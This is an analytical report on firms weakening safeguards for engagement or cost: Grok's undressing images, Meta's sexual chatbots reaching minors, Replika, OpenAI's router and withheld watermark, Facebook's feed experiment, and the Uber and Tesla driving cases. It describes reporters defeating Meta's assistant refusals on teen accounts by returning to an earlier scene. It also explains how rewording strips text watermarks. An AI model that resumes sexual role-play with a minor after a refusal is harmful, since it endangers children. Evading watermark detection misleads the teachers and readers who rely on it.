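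His statement about naked children and the estimates could both be true, since many of the images showed people in underwear or swimwear. His remark about hacking is harder to accept, because Grok was fulfilling plain requests. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined 50,000 requests and found that words such as "put", "remove" and "bikini" were common.

Musk also posted about Grok's rising usage while the criticism mounted. Worldwide downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same days of December, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. The undressing feature may not explain the increase, because Grok had already been growing for a year. Its share of the US chatbot app market went from 1.6% to 15.2% between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The scandal also brought Grok publicity, and some people may have downloaded the separate Grok app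 because, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported, it still undressed people after X had restricted the feature.

Grok's boom was short, whatever caused it. Monthly downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Social Media Today. Over the same months, Grok fell from second to fifth among chatbot apps by daily active users, according to Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). In August, time spent per user, the figure closest to Musk's "user active seconds", dropped 13.5% in a month while it grew 6.8% for a group of competing apps, according to the analytics firm Apptopia. The new limits and the paywall probably caused some of the decline, so it doesn't prove that sexual content fails to hold users, but it leaves xAI with little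 lasting growth to weigh against the damage.

SpaceX has since bought xAI. When it applied to sell shares to the public, it told investors that allegations about Grok's images could lead to lawsuits and loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about those images.

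### Meta's chatbots and the limits Zuckerberg rejected

At the 2023 Defcon hacker conference, contestants tried to make various companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was far less likely to do so than its rivals, but it was also duller. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was upset that the team was playing it too safe, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Meta later exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content, despite staff warnings that this would give adults access to sexualised characters posing as minors, and minors access to characters willing to have sexual conversations.

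The Journal, citing people familiar with the decision, reports that the aim was to make the chatbots as engaging as possible. That wording is the newspaper's, and no Meta document containing it has surfaced. The pressure is clearer in a remark that employees recalled Zuckerberg making in autumn 2024, while complaining about strict conversational limits, among other things: "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this".

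Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal Meta messages from early 2024. New Mexico's attorney general obtained the messages in a lawsuit against Meta, and they became public in January 2026. Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that offering adults romantic AI characters under 18 was not "advisable or defensible", and Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that.

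In March 2024, one Meta employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". The message is more credible because it was written at the time, but it is one employee's account of what the managers of Meta's generative AI products said Zuckerberg had decided. The documents in the filing include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote himself.

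They also contain evidence in Zuckerberg's favour. According to a February 2024 message, he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, cited this and accused the state of "cherry-picking". That is a reasonable objection to the claim that Zuckerberg approved of sexual chat with children, but in the replies Reuters printed, Stone did not address parental controls. If Zuckerberg did give that instruction, Meta carried it out badly, because more than a year later the Journal still found characters posing as school pupils in romantic role-play with adult accounts.

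The Journal reports that Zuckerberg first vetoed a proposal to limit companions to older teenagers, but that after senior executives joined the lobbying in late 2024, he agreed to bar registered teenage accounts from characters made by other users. Meta denies that he resisted safeguards. Its own assistant, which could also do sexual role-play, stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over. When the Journal tested the assistant in January 2025 with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, it often refused at first, but reporters could regularly get past the refusals by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

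Meta called those tests manipulative and "hypothetical". EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* reports Meta's claim that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's answers to under-18s over 30 days. Most teenagers were therefore probably using the chatbots for something else. But if they had received 50 million answers that month (an invented number), 10,000 would have been sexual. Although it disputed the tests, Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from having sexual role-play with the assistant.

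In August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules for the staff and contractors who train its chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, the rules made it acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They described what Meta would tolerate, not always what it preferred, and they forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, which makes this the firmest evidence in the Meta case. After Reuters asked about the passages allowing such conversations, Meta removed them and called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies".

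That explanation is weak because Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, and someone had thought about the limits closely enough to draw a line at 13. Senator Edward Markey told the company that the passage was "inexplicable" and again urged it to keep minors away from its chatbots. In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to AI characters until it could build a new version. Character.AI, which specialises in companions, has also banned open-ended chat for minors. Why Meta wrote the rule remains unclear, since the published passages give no reason for it.

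### Replika's reversal

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data or pay a fine of up to €20 million. Within days, users were complaining that their companions no longer responded to sexual advances, a change Luka had not warned them about. The timing suggests that the order prompted the change, although the order concerned only Italian users and the change also affected people elsewhere, such as Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver.

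*What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023), a Reuters report, tells the story of Butterworth, who had spent three years in what he regarded as a love affair with a Replika named Lily Rose. Other users described something close to bereavement. In March, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February restore erotic role-play (Tong, *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*). Eugenia Kuyda, the founder, gave users' distress as the reason. In a post quoted in TweakTown's *Erotic roleplay AI chatbot users get sexually charged conversations back*, she wrote that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful" for many of them, and that the only remedy was to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were".

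Luka then moved romance into Blush, a separate app for people who want a romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot. By July 2023 Replika had 2 million active users, 500,000 of whom paid (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*). Luka had an obvious financial reason to placate these paying users. It may have had the same reason to restore the feature for new users, but it didn't. The cut-off protected existing relationships and did little to attract new customers, which fits Kuyda's explanation fairly well. But it was a poor safeguard for children, because the date someone joined is no evidence of their age.

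### Engagement, or a belief in adult choice?

None of the three companies has said publicly that it loosened a limit to increase use of its product. Musk came closest in August 2025, when he posted that "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed. Other motives appear in all three cases.

| Company | Evidence that it wanted more use | Evidence of another reason |
|---|---|---|
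| xAI | "User active seconds"; the companions' instructions; Musk's remark about VHS | Musk's long-standing dislike of "over-censoring" |
| Meta | Insiders' accounts of Zuckerberg's complaints after Defcon and about TikTok | A meeting summary that cites "choice and non-censorship" |
| Replika | Its dependence on paying subscribers | Users' distress, which Kuyda gave as the reason |

Musk's dislike of restrictions seems sincere. The Decoder reports that a former employee told The Verge that Musk pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. In March 2026, with lawsuits under way, he still said that Grok's image generator should allow whatever an R-rated film allows, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Haste may have been a third motive. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September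 2025 for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Barrientos's *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns* reports that Kim also accuses xAI of putting speed before safety, but no court has tested his claims.

According to the summary of a February 2024 meeting at Meta, Zuckerberg thought that the "narrative should be framed around" choice and non-censorship, and that adults should be able to have racier conversations. The word "narrative" makes it unclear whether he was stating a principle or choosing how to present a decision he had made for other reasons.

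The belief that adults should choose for themselves is a respectable reason to let them have erotic chats with a machine, but it doesn't justify much of what xAI and Meta did. Unlike actors in an R-rated film, the women in the photos on X had no say, so the user's freedom to choose can't justify that feature. It also doesn't justify making a companion act jealous or revive a flagging conversation, since wanting to stop talking is a choice too. Leaving the decision to adults also gives companies a reason to find out who is an adult. xAI's *Terms of Service* allow teenagers from 13 with a parent's permission, yet Common Sense Media (2026) found that the website did not check ages and that teenagers could easily reach the adult companions.

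Meta's refusal of parental controls fits the principle worst. Letting parents turn a chatbot off gives families a choice and takes nothing from adult users. The most likely downside for Meta was that fewer teenagers would use the product, which strongly suggests a usage motive but doesn't prove one. The evidence is stronger for xAI's companions, because the company put the goal of increasing use in its instructions. For the photo-editing feature, it has come out that the chief executive wanted more use and fewer restrictions and that staff warned him, but nobody has produced a message in which he weighed use against restrictions.

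## Which safeguards were dropped because they slowed a product or cost it users?

OpenAI and Facebook had estimates of how much particular safeguards would reduce use of their products before they withdrew, withheld or weakened them. ChatGPT's daily active users reportedly fell after OpenAI began sending more questions to slower models, and OpenAI withdrew the routing from its free and cheapest plans. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text as AI-written and a rival did not. OpenAI left the marking unreleased for years. In a 2020 experiment, Facebook made harmful posts less visible, and people opened the site less often. It then shipped a weaker version of the change. Nobody has shown that xAI or Meta made such an estimate for a particular safeguard before loosening it.

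### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that reads each message and chooses for the user between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Soon after the launch, Altman said the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

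A week after the Raines first sued, OpenAI announced that the router would also serve as a safeguard. It would switch conversations to a reasoning model when they showed signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models follow safety rules more consistently and are harder to trick, according to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Unlike a fallback to a weaker model, this switch gives the user a more capable model that replies more slowly.

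OpenAI began testing the safety routing in late September, and some people who had chosen GPT-4o were angry that another model was answering them. Turley replied, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, though users who didn't ask might never know about the switch. The Decoder reported that Turley also described a wider trigger than acute distress, covering any "sensitive or emotional topics". A wider trigger misses fewer people in danger, but it also slows down answers for many people who are only sad about a break-up.

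OpenAI sent sensitive messages to its reasoning models for a month at most. On 3 October it updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and said the update handled distress as well as the reasoning model did. It would now send sensitive messages to Instant instead, "to more quickly provide helpful and beneficial responses", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

On 11 December OpenAI stopped all automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan. They would get the new GPT-5.2 Instant unless they picked "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice" and told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Turley's "Code Orange" had set a goal of 5% more daily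 active users by the end of the year. Users' dislike of waiting may explain both the preference and the drop. Reasoning models also cost more to run, and OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, who pay more.

The removal is therefore admitted, but the fall in daily active users rests on one anonymous source, and The Decoder gives no figure for it. The Decoder also describes the rollback as the loss of a safety feature, because the router had been sending messages that showed signs of distress to models designed to handle them. The October change makes that loss look smaller, because by December sensitive messages were already going to a fast model. If speed did weaken this safeguard, it probably did so in October, with much less publicity.

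OpenAI could also have kept reasoning models for people in crisis while dropping them for homework questions. An estimated 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is a hundredth of the 7% of free users whom the router had moved to reasoning models. Emotional topics are much more common, but a trigger limited to signs of crisis would probably have had little effect on daily active users.

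OpenAI has continued to favour speed since then. In January 2026 it cut the time its reasoning model spends on a question at the standard setting, having "observed users prefer faster responses". In February it made another small cut and retired GPT-5 Instant. In its 29 January notice about the retirement, OpenAI did not name the model that would take over sensitive conversations. In August free and Go users were still selecting reasoning manually, through the "Think" option.

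### Was the faster model safe enough?

OpenAI defended the December change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. That is plausible. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October update, and it reported 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). But a fast model can be safer than its predecessor and still less safe than the same model with a router. The failure rate with a router is:

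failure rate = q × r + (1 − q) × f

Here q is the share of distressed conversations that the router recognises, r is the reasoning model's failure rate and f is the fast model's. Suppose that q is 80%, r is 3% and f is 10% (all invented numbers). The system then fails in 4.4% of distressed conversations. If a better fast model cuts f by 65%, to 3.5%, OpenAI can remove the router and truthfully say that ChatGPT has become safer, because the system's failure rate has fallen to 3.5%. If it had kept the router, the rate would have fallen to 3.1%.

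The router adds nothing only if the fast model is at least as good as the reasoning model, which is what OpenAI said of GPT-5 Instant in October. Clinicians could check the same claim for GPT-5.2 by grading both versions' answers to the same conversations without knowing which version wrote them. Many of the conversations should be long, because GPT-4o did far worse in long exchanges than on single prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports on the company's own distress benchmarks, which could supply part of the evidence, though tests by an outside group would be more convincing.

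A fair test would also count the people who give up before a slow answer arrives. Delay can itself be a safety problem, because even an excellent reply doesn't help someone in crisis who has already closed the app. OpenAI would know how often this happened, and if it was common, the October change was a good one.

### How word choices can carry a hidden mark

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which readers can't see but a detector can. Schools could use one to check homework, and readers to check where an article came from. Google's version, SynthID-Text, changes only how the model picks each token and adds minimal latency, according to *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, Nature, 2024).

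A language model normally gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. SynthID-Text draws several candidates and runs a tournament between them. In a simplified version with two candidates and one round, a secret key and the preceding tokens together determine a score of 0 or 1 for each possible token, as if by a coin toss. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random.

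This doesn't make any word more likely on average. Take a word with probability p. Both candidates are that word with probability p², and then it is certain to win. Exactly one of them is that word with probability 2p(1 − p), and then it wins half the time:

p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p

But the winning tokens have more 1s than chance would give. The winner has a 1 three times in four when the two candidates differ, and half the time when they are the same word. If the candidates differ at 40% of positions, 60% of the tokens in the finished text will have 1s, compared with 50% in human-written text.

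Anyone with the key can count the ones. In 200 tokens, human text averages 100 ones and watermarked text averages 120. A detector that flags text with more than 116 ones catches about 70% of watermarked text and wrongly flags about 1% of human text. With 800 tokens, a detector with the same false positive rate catches over 99.9% of watermarked text.

Watermarks fail in computer code and short factual answers because the next token is often nearly certain. Both candidates are then the same, and the key can't affect the choice. Editing also weakens watermarks. In SynthID-Text, each score generally depends on its own token and the four before it, according to *Watermarking* (2026), so one changed word can spoil five scores. If an editor changes a quarter of the words at random, only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the scores survive intact. In the 200-token example, this lowers detection from 70% to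 about 5%.

### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

OpenAI had a text watermark ready by about mid-2023. The Wall Street Journal revealed this in August 2024, reporting that staff had discussed the project for about two years and that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024). Internal documents described by the Journal said the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. The amount of text matters, as the example with 200 and 800 tokens shows.

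In April 2023, OpenAI commissioned a worldwide survey in which people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. It also surveyed ChatGPT users that month. According to the Journal passage quoted by Willison (2024), 69% of them expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. Teachers and readers would get most of the benefit, while the drawbacks would fall on ChatGPT users, whose use OpenAI counts.

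The 30% is a forecast, and people who threaten to leave a product often stay. Some of the lost use would also have been what a watermark is meant to expose, such as students handing in ChatGPT's essays as their own. A company would still have reason to take seriously a warning that nearly a third of its users might cut back. But the question covered only the case where a rival's text stayed unmarked, and far fewer users might cut back if every company marked its text.

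OpenAI gave other reasons in 2024, the first being that people can remove a watermark by having another model reword the text. Research supports this, but *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) says the mark survives light editing better than many critics assume.

OpenAI also warned that even a low false positive rate would lead to many wrong accusations at ChatGPT's scale. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's later test figures for its current detector. With a false positive rate of about 1%, the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. Suppose a school checks 1,000 short answers, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. The detector correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, so about one accusation in ten is false. If the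 students who used ChatGPT change a quarter of the words, the detector correctly flags 17 and still wrongly flags 9, so about one accusation in three is false.

OpenAI objected that detection would be unfair because it would most affect people who write in a second language, who rely more on AI for help. Critics often support this objection with a finding that detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers, but Nemecek and colleagues explain that the finding concerns tools that look for predictable prose. A watermark detector looks for a key, so there is no obvious reason it would mistake plain English for ChatGPT's. But even a perfect detector would expose second-language writers more often, including those who use ChatGPT just to fix their grammar, and a teacher may not distinguish them from someone who asked it for the whole essay.

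It is unclear which of these reasons was decisive. The Journal's documents show that OpenAI had measured the likely loss of users, so this was probably a product veto, but The Decoder describes a company torn between transparency and what users wanted. OpenAI's objections would have justified restricting access to the detector or warning that a flag is not proof. They were weaker grounds for releasing nothing, because without a watermark in the text nobody could use the detector at all.

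### Google's live test, and text marking now

Google faced the same technical limits but still added SynthID-Text to its Gemini chatbot in 2024. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, said a sophisticated method was no use if it couldn't run at the scale of people's AI use, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). To check whether the watermark affected quality, the researchers compared about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without. They found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

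Google's result is evidence against the worry that watermarks make text worse, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's survey. The people OpenAI surveyed feared accusations, which thumbs-up ratings can't measure. Google also ran the test itself and published only totals. It used a setting that leaves each response's word probabilities unchanged, so equal quality was expected.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two smaller models that anyone can download. On 500 prose prompts, the watermark changed the text no more than a fresh random draw did. On 364 programming problems, one model did as well as before, while the other passed its tests 60.7% of the time instead of 63.8%. Detection was much weaker than OpenAI's figures would suggest:

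| Test | Text | False positive rate | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal documents, reported in 2024 | Long enough passages | Not reported | 99.9% |
| OpenAI's 2026 figures, from Rijo | 200 tokens | 1% | About 80% |
| The same, with a quarter of the words changed | 200 tokens | 1% | 17% |
| Nemecek and colleagues, SynthID-Text | 200 tokens | 1% | 39% |
| Nemecek and colleagues, SynthID-Text | 400 tokens | 1% | 56–59% |

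The rows suggest that the "99.9%" figure was a poor guide to how a detector would perform on a paragraph of homework. On code, Nemecek and colleagues' detector did barely better than chance. The rows come from different models and detectors, so they can't be used to rank OpenAI's method against Google's.

Text marking spread in August 2026, when an EU duty to mark AI output took effect. Anthropic now watermarks all text from Claude models released after 2 August, worldwide, and users can't switch it off. Many users protested. Some cancelled their subscriptions, according to press reports cited by Nemecek and colleagues, and a tool claiming to remove the mark drew more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week. TechRadar quoted one user's prediction in its headline, *I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers*. Nemecek and colleagues don't count the cancellations,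 so the protest neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's 30% figure.

On 5 October OpenAI announced its own watermark for text from ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. It said it would start marking text for users in the EU over the following weeks and let business customers elsewhere opt in (Sharma, 2026, *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes the technology as still early and significantly limited, and says researchers will get access to the detector first. The company's doubts about watermarks have hardly changed since 2024. The release doesn't prove that those doubts were an excuse, because a company may have to ship a safeguard it thinks is flawed. But OpenAI is adding the mark by default only where the law requires it, even though it would no longer be going first, since Google and Anthropic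 already mark their text.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiment

OpenAI had no sycophancy test when it released HH, but a good measurement of harm might not have been enough to protect users. Facebook had one five years earlier, in 2020, when its staff asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The posts with the largest audiences were more likely to be bad. Staff trained a machine-learning system to predict which posts users would call bad, and showed those posts less prominently.

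In early tests the system worked, but people opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched how often people did so, a measure the company called "sessions". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times report (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), quotes an internal staff summary: "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". Staff then tried a version that demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, but sessions did not fall, and Facebook approved it.

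This is unusually good evidence of a product veto, because the staff who ran the experiment wrote down the reason at the time. A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, said that no change to the news feed "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the newspaper's sources had no power to decide. But time spent could still have been the main reason, and the summary is evidence whatever authority the sources had. Roose and colleagues don't say how far sessions fell. A large fall might have meant that the system was also hiding posts people valued, since it predicted which posts users would consider "bad for the world" and did not measure injury.

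The measurement did achieve something. Without it, Facebook would have had no system to approve, and the weaker version still demoted some bad posts. What the staff lacked was an agreed price for harm. A company that weighs harm against use might score each version like this:

value = a × harm prevented − b × sessions lost

The weights a and b set how much each is worth, so a large enough reduction in harm can justify losing some sessions. Facebook seems to have followed a different rule, which was to prevent as much harm as possible without reducing sessions. Under that rule, even a very large reduction in harm can't justify a small drop in sessions, and measuring the harm more precisely doesn't change that. Nobody has published such a rule from Facebook, but the staff's summary and the version that shipped both fit it.

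Days after the November 2020 election, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to have Facebook give more prominence to news publishers that scored well on an internal quality ranking. Some staff wanted to keep the calmer feed, although its effect on the time people spent on Facebook was unclear. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent.

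## How did ride comfort and cost weaken safeguards in automated driving?

Public investigators have examined automated driving far more closely than anyone has examined a chatbot, so the evidence depends less on leaks and lawsuits. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last ten seconds before the crash. Uber had switched off one emergency braking system, restricted another and halved the crew. For Tesla, the evidence about motive comes from unnamed insiders, but a regulator has analysed hundreds of crashes.

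### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph at night. Its software used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to sort objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It then used each object's type and earlier positions to predict its path. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

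| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her about 107 metres away |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
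| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Too late to steer; software holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alarm sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

Whenever the software changed how it classified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects, none of them crossing, although she was walking steadily across the road. The software also did not allow for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers and the operators routinely encountered them. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

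### Two emergency brakes

Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system turned both off whenever the computer was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the car's brake unit could not choose between competing commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her in 17 of the simulations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. The Uber car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the speed at which Volvo's pedestrian detection was supposed to stop working. But when Thatcham Research, a British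 testing organisation, drove a real XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

The interference was real, but Uber could fix it. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. Nobody has shown that Uber considered this work earlier and rejected it as too slow or expensive, so the evidence that product requirements overrode the safeguard is weak. Uber did, however, choose to test on public roads before doing the work.

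Uber restricted its own emergency braking. When avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than set limits, the software began "action suppression", a one-second pause in which it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the danger remained after the pause, the car braked if it could still prevent the crash within those limits. If it couldn't, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently.

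Uber said it was worried about false alarms that would cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers", according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber aimed to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the board's preliminary findings, quoted by Connecticut Public (2018). That could make the ride more comfortable, but it could also make it safer, since a driver behind may not stop in time when a car brakes hard needlessly. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not report how many of the 25 followed a needless stop, but it accepted that a brief pause "may be reasonable from a technical perspective".

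### What one second was worth

Action suppression reduced false alarms at the price of later braking in real emergencies. Braking at once is the better choice when

p × D > (1 − p) × F

If waiting a second in a real emergency does 100 times as much harm as a needless hard stop (an invented ratio), the car should brake at once whenever more than about one alarm in 100 is genuine. The harm from waiting is large because a car at 43 mph covers 19 metres in a second.

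The effect on Herzberg's crash can be estimated. When the pause began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and had about 22 metres to go. Uber's braking limit was 7 m/s², and braking at that rate throughout gives an impact speed of

v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

That is 18 mph, less than half the actual speed. But Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, so even without the pause the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at 22 to 24 mph. The jerk limit therefore mattered at least as much as the better-known pause. Passengers feel jerk as a jolt, so this limit was the part of the design most closely connected with comfort, though Uber had stopped carrying passengers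 in its test cars four months before the crash.

The rule for crashes that the car could no longer avoid is the hardest to defend. The software braked hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely, even though a slower impact is much less dangerous for a pedestrian. By then it had also spent a second checking the hazard, so a false alarm was less likely.

### Why the operator was a poor substitute

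Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to do what its software would not. That night she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

The operator was only partly to blame, because people are very bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as the machine improves. She had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. The car also gave her no signal when action suppression began, so even an operator watching the road could not have known whether the car was about to brake or she had to. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

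Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use and dismissed nine of them.

Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed that employee and gave the driver a simpler tablet for the task. It told the NTSB that the change allowed it to put more test vehicles on the road. This is the clearest example in the Uber case of a product requirement overriding a safeguard, because the company gave the reason. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second employee might have noticed Herzberg, and would surely have noticed the television show, even if the job was to take notes rather than watch for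 hazards.

Each of Uber's decisions looked safer than it was because other protections seemed to remain. As an invented example, suppose that an automatic brake misses 20% of hazards, the driver 20% and the passenger 50%, and that their failures are independent. Together they miss 2% of hazards. Without the brake, that rises to 10%, and without the passenger as well, it rises to 20%. The real increase is probably larger, since a driver left alone with nothing to do pays less attention.

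### The probable cause, and what Uber changed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

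A critic at Visual Expert objects that the board's formal statement left the driving software out of the contributing factors. The criticism is fair, and the formal statement is the part most people read. But the board did conclude elsewhere in its findings that Uber had increased the risk by switching off Volvo's automatic braking and by not letting its own system brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

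Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking system switched on, removed action suppression, and changed the software to account for jaywalkers and store their past positions. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

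Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped the pause. Better software had apparently made the pause unnecessary, but by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 45 mph, the car would have had to decide earlier, with less information.

### Tesla's choice of driver monitoring

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane. Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. Both require the driver to pay attention, so the main safeguard is the monitoring that checks for this.

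In 2018 The Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla's engineers had repeatedly discussed adding sensors to check that drivers were watching the road or holding the wheel. According to passages quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Didn't Add Eye-Tracking And Steering Wheel Sensors To Autopilot Over Cost*, executives including Elon Musk rejected the sensors because of their cost and fears that the technology would not work or would annoy drivers by beeping too often. "It came down to cost, and Elon was confident we wouldn't need it," one source said. People familiar with the matter also described pressure to reach a certain profit margin on each car.

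Musk called this false, writing that Tesla had rejected eye tracking "for being ineffective, not for cost", according to Engadget's *Tesla reportedly nixed Autopilot safeguards for cost and ineffectiveness* (2018). He did not address the steering-wheel sensors, and the Journal had also listed doubts about effectiveness among the reasons. The two accounts differ mainly over how important cost was, and no Tesla document has settled that.

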